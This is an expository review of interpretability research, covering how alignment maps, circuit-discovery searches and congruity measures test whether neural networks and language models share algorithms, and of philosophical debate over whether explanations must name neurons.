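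A transplant produces a mixture, such as the serial number of (4, 5, 9) in the place for a + b and that of (1, 2, 3) in the spare place. If no input produces this mixture naturally, the map can send it back to any unused pattern of activity. A map that supports (a + b) + c sends it to a pattern that makes the network output 12. A different map that supports a + (b + c) sends the corresponding mixture to a pattern that makes the network output 15. There are always enough unused patterns, since the mixtures are countable and uncountably many patterns lead to each output.

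The map in this proof is a giant lookup table that contains the algorithm's arithmetic, so the network only has to turn a suitable pattern into an answer.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The simplest assigned whole neurons to variables, the second could rotate or reflect the activity, and the third was a reversible neural network, in which every step can be undone. They trained the last two to make the outputs of the network under study match the algorithm's after transplants, which is how researchers normally search for alignments.

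In one task, a network with three layers of 16 units received four items and had to judge whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. One algorithm for this works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Linear maps between this algorithm and the network were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the two results are no longer separately available there. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

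The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model had to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps gave 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models had still not learned the task by the end of training, and training made them harder to align with the algorithm.

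The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes the network solves the task. They can still score well because accuracy is measured only on runs with a transplant, where the map can supply the answer.

The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let p, q and r be statements about the input, each true or false. The expressions (p and q) or (q and r), and q and (p or r), always have the same value but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first expression in fixed groups of neurons in its second layer, and another to store those of the second expression. They then tested each network for both algorithms.

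| Algorithm built into the network | Map | Accuracy of that algorithm | Accuracy of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | linear | perfect | about 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | nonlinear | near perfect | near perfect |
| q and (p or r) | linear | perfect | about 65% |
| q and (p or r) | nonlinear | perfect | perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and nonlinear maps could not. But the comparison favours linear maps, because training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons. It doesn't show that linear maps would find an algorithm that a network stores in a more complicated way.

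### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even with very simple maps, more than one explanation may fit a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

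They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that compute XOR without error when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label the activity of every unit as 0 or 1 so that each unit acted as a logic gate on the units feeding it. They found 45,543 ways in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The number is large partly because there may be more than one threshold for reading a unit's activity as 0 or 1. A unit that adds the two inputs has activity 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.5 as a 1, and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

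Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for sets of units that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms had alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, 159 in total, not counting those that a broader alignment already covered.

The numbers grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

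These totals overstate the problem for anyone who wants only an algorithmic-level description. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but that difference doesn't matter in a description that leaves out units. The two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are still a problem, because they give different descriptions even at the algorithmic level.

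XOR is also an unusually weak test, since it has only four distinct inputs apart from noise. Méloux and colleagues tried a harder task, training a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and examined its last few layers, again three units wide. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. Richer tasks and larger models may allow fewer explanations, but as Méloux and colleagues point out, somebody would have to show this.

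### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to rule out the lookup table by allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do. In the largest Pythia model they tested, a complex map aligned almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to lean towards linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may supply part of the answer.

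A researcher who allows only linear maps might wrongly conclude that a network lacks a variable that it stores nonlinearly. Some of the networks described earlier stored a remembered size as a cycle of activity, and one of Qian and Pehlevan's networks needed a nonlinear decoder to reveal the context accurately. Allowing slightly more complex maps raises the question of how much complexity is too much, which research on probes never settled either.

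Requiring the map to be linear doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm either. Suppose the hidden layer holds only copies of a, b and c, and the output adds all three in one step. This network passes every test for (a + b) + c under the linear map (a + b, a − b, c), and every test for a + (b + c) under the linear map (b + c, b − c, a), although it never computes a + b or b + c as a separate step.

### Testing on new inputs

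Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, where a lookup table should fail. Sutter and colleagues did this with the task about Juana and Kristi. Their main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When the names also differed, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still aligned perfectly and linear maps did fairly well.

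This test can tell a trained network from an untrained one, but it can't always tell two algorithms apart. The nonlinear maps that fitted the wrong algorithm in the table above also passed when scored on new inputs. They may have learned a general rule for converting one algorithm's variables into the other's.

The result also depends on what counts as new. New sentences weren't enough to expose the problem with the untrained model, so a researcher who hadn't thought of changing the names would have missed it. A failure can also be ambiguous, because the map may have had too little capacity or data. For the pair-matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that merely copies the first item and does everything else at the end. Their nonlinear map's accuracy on its training examples was over 99% when there were 1,000 of them, but stayed below 55% when there were 1,280,000. The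 activity probably contained the information, since no two inputs produced the same pattern, but the map was too small to extract it for so many inputs.

Researchers can test a map further with new kinds of intervention. For example, a map fitted to transplants of one variable at a time might fail when they transplant two variables from different sources. Including more kinds of intervention broadens the claim being tested, but each kind takes the network further from its normal activity.

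### Combining partial algorithms

A proposed algorithm often fits only part of the time. If 70% of transplants succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) deal with this by assigning different algorithms to different inputs.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Using linear maps, they could find each number separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, no sum of two numbers fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs. This is probably because the model reads from left to right and can't see the third number while it processes the second.

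One algorithm fitted perfectly in every layer, but its only internal variable is the total of all three numbers, so it doesn't explain how the network reaches that total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the *strength* of an explanation as the share of inputs it explains without using this trivial algorithm. Explaining more inputs usually means accepting more failed transplants.

Combining algorithms improves the trade-off. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required every transplant to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the expressions, but one pair covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of transplants to succeed, single algorithms covered all 64.

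Combining algorithms makes the description longer and less general. Pîslar and colleagues group inputs according to which transplants succeed. Unless someone finds a rule behind the groups, such as "the network adds the first two numbers first when they are small", we can't use the combined description to predict which algorithm the network will follow on a new input. This approach also relies on linear maps, because with unrestricted maps any one of the algorithms could have fitted every input.

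### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to predict a network's outputs or change its behaviour might accept any explanation that lets them do so.

This is reasonable as long as the purpose is clear. But a researcher who accepts several explanations can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm the network uses. Explanations that match on every intervention tested so far may still predict different results for the next, and then it matters which explanation the researcher relied on.

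For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network and giving causal evidence for leaving a part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more unit.

### What a shared description then claims

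If any map is allowed, two networks that solve the same task and satisfy the theorem's assumptions share *every* algorithm that solves the task and fits inside both. In that case, saying that one of these algorithms is invariant across networks with different dynamics adds little to saying that the networks behave alike.

The claim has more content when the map is simple. In both networks A and B, the two linear integrators with different dynamics, the same map gives the running total by adding the two units. Langdon and Engel's latent circuits allow more freedom, since each network has its own table Q. But Q is linear, and the network's real weights, which the fit hadn't used, provided a check on it that isn't available for a lookup table.

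A nonlinear map can also be informative if the researcher fixes the rule for building it before proposing an algorithm. For example, Turner and colleagues' rule for merging states can merge a whole cycle of activity into one remembered value, but it doesn't refer to any candidate algorithm, so nobody can adjust it to favour one.

Anyone who reports that networks share an algorithm should therefore say which maps they allowed and how well rival algorithms did under the same maps. In the networks with a known algorithm, a perfect score with linear maps helped identify the algorithm, because the rival reached only 65% or 75%. With nonlinear maps, a perfect score was almost no evidence of which algorithm the network used.

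## Do different circuits in a language model mean different computations?

Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for XOR in one small network. A pretrained language model has far more connections, yet interpretability researchers often describe only one circuit per task. If they repeat the search and get a different circuit, the model may have a second way of doing the task, or the search may have picked different connections that serve the same computation.

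### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's activity separately. These components add their outputs to a running total that later components take as input, so each component connects to every later one.

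To find a circuit, researchers prepare a prompt on which the model does the task and a corrupted copy that lacks the information the task needs. They run the model on the good prompt but replace what one connection carries with its value from the corrupted one. If the model's probabilities for the next token barely change, they leave that connection corrupted and go on to the next. The connections that survive form the circuit. ACDC, a widely used program of this kind, removes a connection e from the current circuit C if

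KL(full model ‖ C without e) < τ

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

The order in which a search removes connections can change which circuit it finds. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough for the task. Removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it. Removing the second would then make the model fail at the task, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the second, it would have kept the first instead.

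### 75 circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt in their task contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model must predict the target. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

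The models depended on these circuits. Removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and almost to zero in the other six. The circuits also looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, an average of only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions.

But the circuits worked almost as well on other words as on those they came from. In the largest model, their average accuracy was 88% on their original condition and 86% on the others. The clearest exception was this model's circuits for common words, which scored only 72% on rare words, while its circuits for rare words scored 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word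 circuits.

In the four models with more than 70 million weights, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The connections found in all five conditions did much worse on their own, keeping 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding connections from one condition's circuit to this smaller set raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition's words and by 73 points on the others. If the added connections had been specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other conditions' words.

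Much of the variation comes from the search itself. Within a single band, only 21–27% of the connections in the largest model turned up in all three searches. The resulting circuits still did equally well on one another's test words.

### Keeping connections or keeping components

The result of testing a circuit depends on the test method. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from component A to component B, but not the one from A to C. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps A→B and corrupts A→C. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all of A's outgoing connections because A belongs to the circuit, so the signal can also travel along connections that the search discarded, such as A→C.

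Switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A very incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect under source-level evaluation. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is why earlier studies, most of which kept whole components, did not reveal how many sets of connections would be sufficient.

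### What the transfer test can detect

To check that their method could find a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers broke copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers broke the memorised answers but not copying. The circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, whereas circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

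The two rules require different answers to the same prompt, so this control shows that the method can detect circuits that compute different functions, but not that it can detect different algorithms for the same function. Two circuits that copy the right word by different steps would both pass on every frequency band, just as an integrator with one running total makes the same choice on every trial as an integrator with two.

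The components in the core are better evidence for a single algorithm. Suppose a prompt contains A B C D E F, then ten other words, then A B C D E. A *previous-token head* records at each position which token came just before, so the position of F records that it follows E. When the model reaches the second E, an *induction head* attends to a position with that record and copies the token there, which is F. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the strict core in all five models, and heads with the induction pattern were overrepresented there in the four larger ones. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were in the strict core.

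The researchers also transplanted activity at the last position between runs whose words came from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. The transplants worked best in the later layers, where the activity may hold little besides the answer, so they are weaker evidence about the steps that lead to the answer.

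Bayat Makou and colleagues measured a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, for connections tested on the band they came from. The advantage disappeared when they set the removed connections to zero instead of to corrupted values. But this harsher test also brought the three largest models close to chance, where any advantage would be hard to detect. The test could also have missed smaller effects. The method treats a connection as the same at every token position and a component as a single unit, so it would miss a difference if rare and common words used one connection at different positions, or different features inside one head.

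In a smaller replication, the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and the circuits again differed in structure and transferred well. Neither result shows whether the intact model has several working routes or only many sets of connections that suffice once the rest have been removed.

### Nearly separate circuits in one model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They mainly used GPT-2 small and the *indirect-object task*, in which a model must name the recipient, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The giver's name appears twice in the prompt and the recipient's once. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Qian and Pehlevan similarly penalised recurrent networks for resembling an earlier one. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289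 connections and shared only 96. When every connection outside a circuit was set to zero, the circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on every sentence.

Twenty such searches had only 11 connections in common, yet those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Three of them alone gave 87%. In the intact model, removing any one of these three had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable and that the task has no unique mechanism. But the 11 shared connections work well on their own, so this result conflicts less with a shared mechanism than the 4% overlap suggests.

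A circuit that performs well in isolation may not work the way the full model does. The three connections run from the input through the first MLP block to one late attention head, then to the output. They supply the content that the head copies, but nothing that could direct its attention to a particular word, so the head probably attends to all earlier words equally and lowers the score of whichever name appears more often. In the published account of GPT-2 small, some heads suppress the repeated name and name-mover heads copy the other one. If the three-connection circuit does work by counting, two circuits from one model can carry out different computations.

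### Comparing models without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They compare families of networks because one network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit many networks. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

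Nobody can list all those networks, so their *congruity* algorithm samples them. Each round has three steps:

1. Find components of each model that don't affect the task, and replace the outputs of some of them with values from another input. The altered model should still use the same algorithm. Make two such variants of each model.
2. Measure the distance between variants by how badly a linear map predicts one's activity from the other's, in both directions.
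3. Add 1 to the score s if a variant of the first model is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second model. Then do the same starting from the second model.

After n rounds,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models have the same set of implementations, a sibling should be closer about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If the sibling is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. Comparing with siblings gives the measure a baseline, which a raw similarity score such as SVCCA doesn't have.

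Sun and Toneva first tested this in a case where they knew the answer. They hand-wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

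They turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. The table below gives the scores for different algorithms and for a later test on real language models. The last column shows what each score implies if siblings were closer at least half the time.

| Comparison | Average congruity | How often the sibling was closer |
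|---|---|---|
| Among the sorting algorithms | 0.43 | about 79% |
| Sorting and counting | 0.01 | over 99% |
| GPT-2 and Pythia models | 0.13 | about 94% |
| Within each of these two families | 0.73 and 0.92 | about 64% and 54% |

The sorting algorithms scored in between because they share their first step. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

The language models did the indirect-object task and had between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. The low score between the two families therefore confirms a known difference. There were some exceptions, such as Pythia-160M, which was somewhat closer to GPT-2 medium than expected.

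High scores are more informative than low ones here. In the test with hand-written algorithms, siblings had different weights and often different architectures. The siblings of a pretrained model are the same network with a few unimportant heads altered, so we would expect them to resemble each other more than any other model, even one that uses the same algorithm. Strikingly, models of different sizes within a family were almost indistinguishable from siblings. The gap between families could partly reflect differences in training or design that have nothing to do with the task.

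Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. The congruity between GPT-2 predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech was 0.48, slightly above the average among the sorting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva also prove a bound, which has roughly this form:

distance between algorithms ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + distance between activities + error terms

An algorithm's *spread* is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. A short, general description has many implementations and therefore a large spread, so a close match in activity guarantees less about it than about a detailed description.

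### From a small model to a large one

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and compared circuits within each model, while Sun and Toneva kept the task the same and changed the model. So the first study's finding of a single computation behind many circuits is consistent with the second's finding that two model families do a task differently.

The copying results suggest that a list of connections from a small model won't carry over to a larger one, since even two searches of the same model find different connections. The steps, such as recording the previous token and then looking for a match, might carry over. The congruity scores support reusing the steps within a model family. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for the indirect-object task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to explain Pythia-2.8B. It would be a mistake to assume the same between GPT-2 and Pythia. Even where congruity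 is high, the researcher still has to find the parts of the larger model that carry out the steps.

Later work finds similar differences between families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active weights. On the indirect-object task, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia but slightly raised it in OLMo. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on name-mover heads. Xu chose these heads by where they attend, which is not the same as what they compute. All three models might still fit a coarser description, such as "find the name that appears only once".

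Researchers can partly predict one model's circuit from another's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that learns which components of a small model correspond to which components of a larger one. The method worked best for predicting a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model's circuit from a 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model's, and less well across larger size gaps and in the Qwen-2.5 family.

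Similar circuits may not mean similar computations, either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits made of whole components for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. With one search method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while the circuits that two search methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. With the first method, removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Similarity between a small and a large model's circuits may therefore come from components that nearly every task needs.

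Some differences between circuits seem to reflect different computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports pairs of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different variant of the same task, that fail on each other's variant. In another case, the circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit did not handle three operands. A large model may therefore need more than one explanation for what looks like a single task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) identifies three mechanisms for choosing a pronoun in models with 1 to 9 billion weights, and the easiest one to recover varies by model.

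Researchers can also test directly whether two models track the same variable, without comparing circuits. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on the outputs of a hidden Markov model, a process that switches at random between states an observer can't see. An ideal observer would keep a running probability for each state, much as in the reversal-learning task. A linear probe could read these probabilities from the activity of both models. Transplanting the activity that carries them usually changed the output as the ideal observer's calculation predicts, and the transplants worked in the same layers and token positions in both models. The two models are close in size and belong to one family, so this is about the easiest case for an explanation to carry over.

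## Must an explanation name the neurons?

The steps that Pythia-160M follows in the indirect-object task may be enough to explain how Pythia-2.8B does the task, although the two models have different components. Some philosophers of neuroscience would reply that the steps alone explain neither model. This dispute about what counts as an explanation began over models of the brain. It also has practical consequences, because some predictions require a description that includes neurons.

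### The case for naming the parts

David Kaplan and Carl Craver published the best-known version of the demand in 2011, as the *model-to-mechanism-mapping* requirement, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces it, and if the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, notes that the requirement has two wordings. Kaplan and Craver's joint paper seems to require that every variable correspond to something in the mechanism. In a paper Kaplan wrote alone, a model explains *to the extent that* its variables correspond to the mechanism, which makes explanation a matter of degree.

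The requirement rests on the difference between predicting and explaining. In the evidence task with 30 samples, a chain of 30 units makes the same choices as an integrator. The description "it stores a single running total" therefore predicts every choice the chain makes, but it is false, and finding this out requires looking at what holds the evidence. Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide a gap in an explanation, because they name a kind of activity without specifying what carries it out. The claim "the network estimates the chance of a reversal" has this gap until someone shows what activity changes after each outcome and what causes the change.

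Kaplan thinks that, other things being equal, a more detailed and accurate model explains better. One of his examples is the nerve impulse, where researchers have kept adding biophysical detail to the model that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952. He still allows modellers to leave out details that nobody knows or that would make the model too hard to compute.

Naming parts also makes it easier to notice that an explanation is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups of researchers who explained how the same network does an algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. If both groups had given vaguer descriptions, nobody would have known that they disagreed.

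### The case for leaving them out

A list of one system's parts can't explain why systems with different parts behave alike. The philosopher Robert Batterman made this point about phase transitions in physics, where a good model leaves out microscopic details that make no difference to the behaviour. Chirimuuta finds the same practice in neuroscience and calls such models *minimal*. Their makers would leave out these details even if they had perfect data and unlimited computing power.

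One of Chirimuuta's examples is *normalisation*, which Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call a canonical neural computation because it occurs in many circuits with different biophysics. In a simple form,

response = drive / (c + total drive to the neighbouring neurons and itself)

where c is a constant. If c is 5 and two neurons receive drives of 10 and 5, they respond at 0.50 and 0.25. Doubling both drives, as a stronger stimulus might, gives 0.57 and 0.29. The responses barely rise, and one is still twice the other. This is true whatever process in the cells does the dividing.

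Chirimuuta adds that such models answer a question about purpose. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and normalisation lets it signal relative differences within that range. Similarly, a neuroscientist who knew only what a nerve impulse is and how a cell generates it would not know that impulses carry information, and so could not connect them to seeing or remembering.

The low-rank networks described earlier illustrate the argument mathematically. The equation for κ contains only averages over the units, which explains why two networks with different weights can behave alike. A list of either network's million weights would not explain this.

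Mechanists can fairly reply that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had to start from the weights to find out which details didn't matter. Nobody has such a derivation for cortex. But the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Craver accepts that some explanations in neuroscience may not be mechanistic. Chirimuuta accepts that biology loosely constrains computational explanations, but rejects Kaplan's stronger claim that *all* explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic.

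### Abstract descriptions that answer to the parts

An intermediate view treats the algorithm as an abstract description of the mechanism. Bechtel and Shagrir's example is a pattern common in maps of brain connections, in which one region has two-way connections with two others. In models, this arrangement helps distant regions synchronise their activity without a lag, whatever the regions consist of. But knowledge of the parts can also rule an algorithm out. For instance, a network of purely linear units can't rotate its selection vector when a context signal arrives, so anyone who knows the units are linear can discard an explanation that relies on that rotation.

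Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that an abstract model can itself be mechanistic. They point out that experimenters also leave out details. Someone who records spikes and averages them over time, cells or trials has already decided that much of the cell's chemistry doesn't matter for the behaviour being studied. The standard artificial unit is a formal version of what physiologists have measured in the visual system, and modellers can replace it if physiologists find a better formula.

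Cao and Yamins propose an expanded requirement, 3M++, with two conditions. The model must be *runnable*, meaning that it includes enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. Researchers must also map the model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain to another's. No two monkeys have neurons that match one for one, so it would be unreasonable to require such a match between a model and a brain.

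The second condition gives a way to decide how flexible an alignment map may be. When a linear map is enough to match two monkeys, a model fails if it needs a lookup table to match either one. But this standard is only as good as the comparison between animals. The rats that Pagan and colleagues studied seem to have used different mechanisms for the same task, and a map flexible enough to match them all could hide that difference.

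Cao and Yamins also think an explanatory model should be intelligible, meaning that people can reason with it. A large network could meet both conditions of 3M++ and still be too complicated to reason with. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that neuroscience researchers disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work.

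### What would change if the neurons were different?

Naming the neurons often adds nothing when we predict a network's choices on familiar trials. The linear networks A and B give the same output for every sequence of inputs, so we can predict that output without looking at their units.

Predicting the effect of a lesion can require naming the neurons, since silencing one unit made A and B choose opposite sides. The same is true of drugs. In the simulations of Prinz and colleagues, most synapses were strong in some working lobster circuits and absent in others. A drug that blocked one of those synapses would do nothing in a circuit that lacked it, but might disrupt the rhythm in a circuit that relied on it. The description "three neurons fire in a fixed order" is true of both circuits, so it can't be used to predict which one the drug will affect.

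How much detail we need to predict failures on unfamiliar inputs varies between networks. To predict that one of Turner and colleagues' networks would respond too early when the second pulse came late, we need to know that it counts down, but not which units do the counting. Hawes and Nolan's agents needed many weak rank-one parts of their weights to handle new speeds, so predicting how they fail takes a lot of detail about connections, although each of those parts is a pattern across many units rather than a single neuron.

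### Learning depends on more than current behaviour

Learning is a harder test for a description without neurons, because training changes the weights themselves. A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the problem. The unit multiplies the input x by a weight m, and the output multiplies the unit's activity by a weight z, so the output is zmx. A network with m = 1 and z = 1 and a network with m = 2 and z = 0.5 both output x. If we train them by gradient descent to reduce an error L, the product p = zm changes at the rate

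dp/dt = −(m² + z²) · dL/dp

The sum m² + z² is 2 in one network and 4.25 in the other, so the network with the larger sum starts learning more than twice as fast.

Ger and Barak derived the equivalent equations for rank-one recurrent networks. They needed ten numbers to predict how a linear network learns, and they call six of them "loss-invisible" because those six do not affect the network's current error.

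Some of the six quantities still affect what someone recording the units would see. In the one-unit example, the hidden activity is x in one network and 2x in the other. In the recurrent networks, three of the six quantities depend only on the input weights and on the vector that distributes recurrent activity to the units. By Ger and Barak's equation for the units' activity, these three affect how large the activity is. The other three depend only on the readout weights and the vector that sums up the recurrent activity, and no recording of the undisturbed network would reveal them.

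Ger and Barak then asked whether the invisible quantities could store a record of past training. They trained a linear network on task A, then task B, then A again. All ten quantities returned exactly to their earlier values, so the network kept no trace of B. The one-unit network shows why, since gradient descent in very small steps never changes m² − z². When the product zm returns to its old value, m and z therefore do too. Adding noise to the training targets can change m² − z², as can using Adam, a widely used training method.

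Nonlinear networks can keep a trace more easily. The size of their units' activity affects the output, so three of the six invisible quantities become visible. The three that remain invisible are the ones that no recording would reveal. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of networks with identical starting points. One network in each pair learned to remember the sign of the latest pulse, the other learned to integrate a stimulus, and then both learned the same third task. Ger and Barak used a classifier to predict from the ten quantities which task each network had learned first. After they added a little noise to the quantities, the classifier did no better than chance with the visible ones but still succeeded with the invisible ones.

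This last experiment simulated the ten equations, not full networks. The nonlinear theory also assumes that the weights stay Gaussian, which can fail with larger training steps or Adam. Cortex may not learn by gradient descent, either. But within these limits, networks that respond identically can still carry traces of different training.

Mechanists can take this as evidence that something below the algorithm matters. It is weaker evidence that *neurons* matter, because each of the extra quantities is an average over all the units. Two linear networks with the same ten values learn the same way even if no unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

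### How much biology does a single neuron need?

An explanation that includes neurons might still leave out most of their biology. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish details that *constrain* which algorithms a brain can use from details that *serve* whichever algorithm it has. In a computer, the amount of memory constrains the algorithm, while the chemical treatment of the silicon serves any algorithm equally well. They think a few constraints can predict much of what individual neurons respond to. The two they stress most are that firing rates can't be negative and that energy is limited.

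Suppose two neurons encode two independent variables, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could encode one variable, or the two could encode the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, from which a linear readout recovers a and b just as well. Firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline rate, which is 1 for a separate variable and √2 for a mixture. If energy use is the sum of the two neurons' mean squared rates, the separate code uses 2.67 units and the mixed code uses 4.67, so saving energy favours encoding each variable in its own neuron.

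The prediction depends on how the variables occur together. If extreme values of a and b never coincide, so that |a| + |b| is at most 1, the theory assigns a penalty of 1.33 to the mixed code and 2.33 to the separate code. In the prefrontal recordings that Kobak and colleagues analysed, most neurons mixed several variables. The theory could account for these neurons, but somebody would have to show that the statistics of those tasks favour mixing.

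Whittington and Dorrell also argue that single neurons can reveal the algorithm. They discuss a version of the XOR task in which a third input, of strength Δ, gives the answer directly. When Δ is large, a trained network uses two hidden neurons to read the answer from that input. When Δ is small, the network solves XOR itself, with one hidden neuron for each of the four possible input combinations. The individual neurons' responses make it obvious which solution the network has learned. So researchers may need to look at neurons to find the right algorithmic-level description, even if that description doesn't mention them.

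Whittington and Dorrell guess that ion channels, dendrites and the brain's non-neuronal cells seldom affect which algorithm the brain uses. They describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", partly because testing it requires knowing the algorithm, and nobody knows the one for vision. Even if they are right, details that only implement the algorithm can matter a great deal for other purposes, such as medicine, since many drugs act on ion channels.

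### The practical turn in AI

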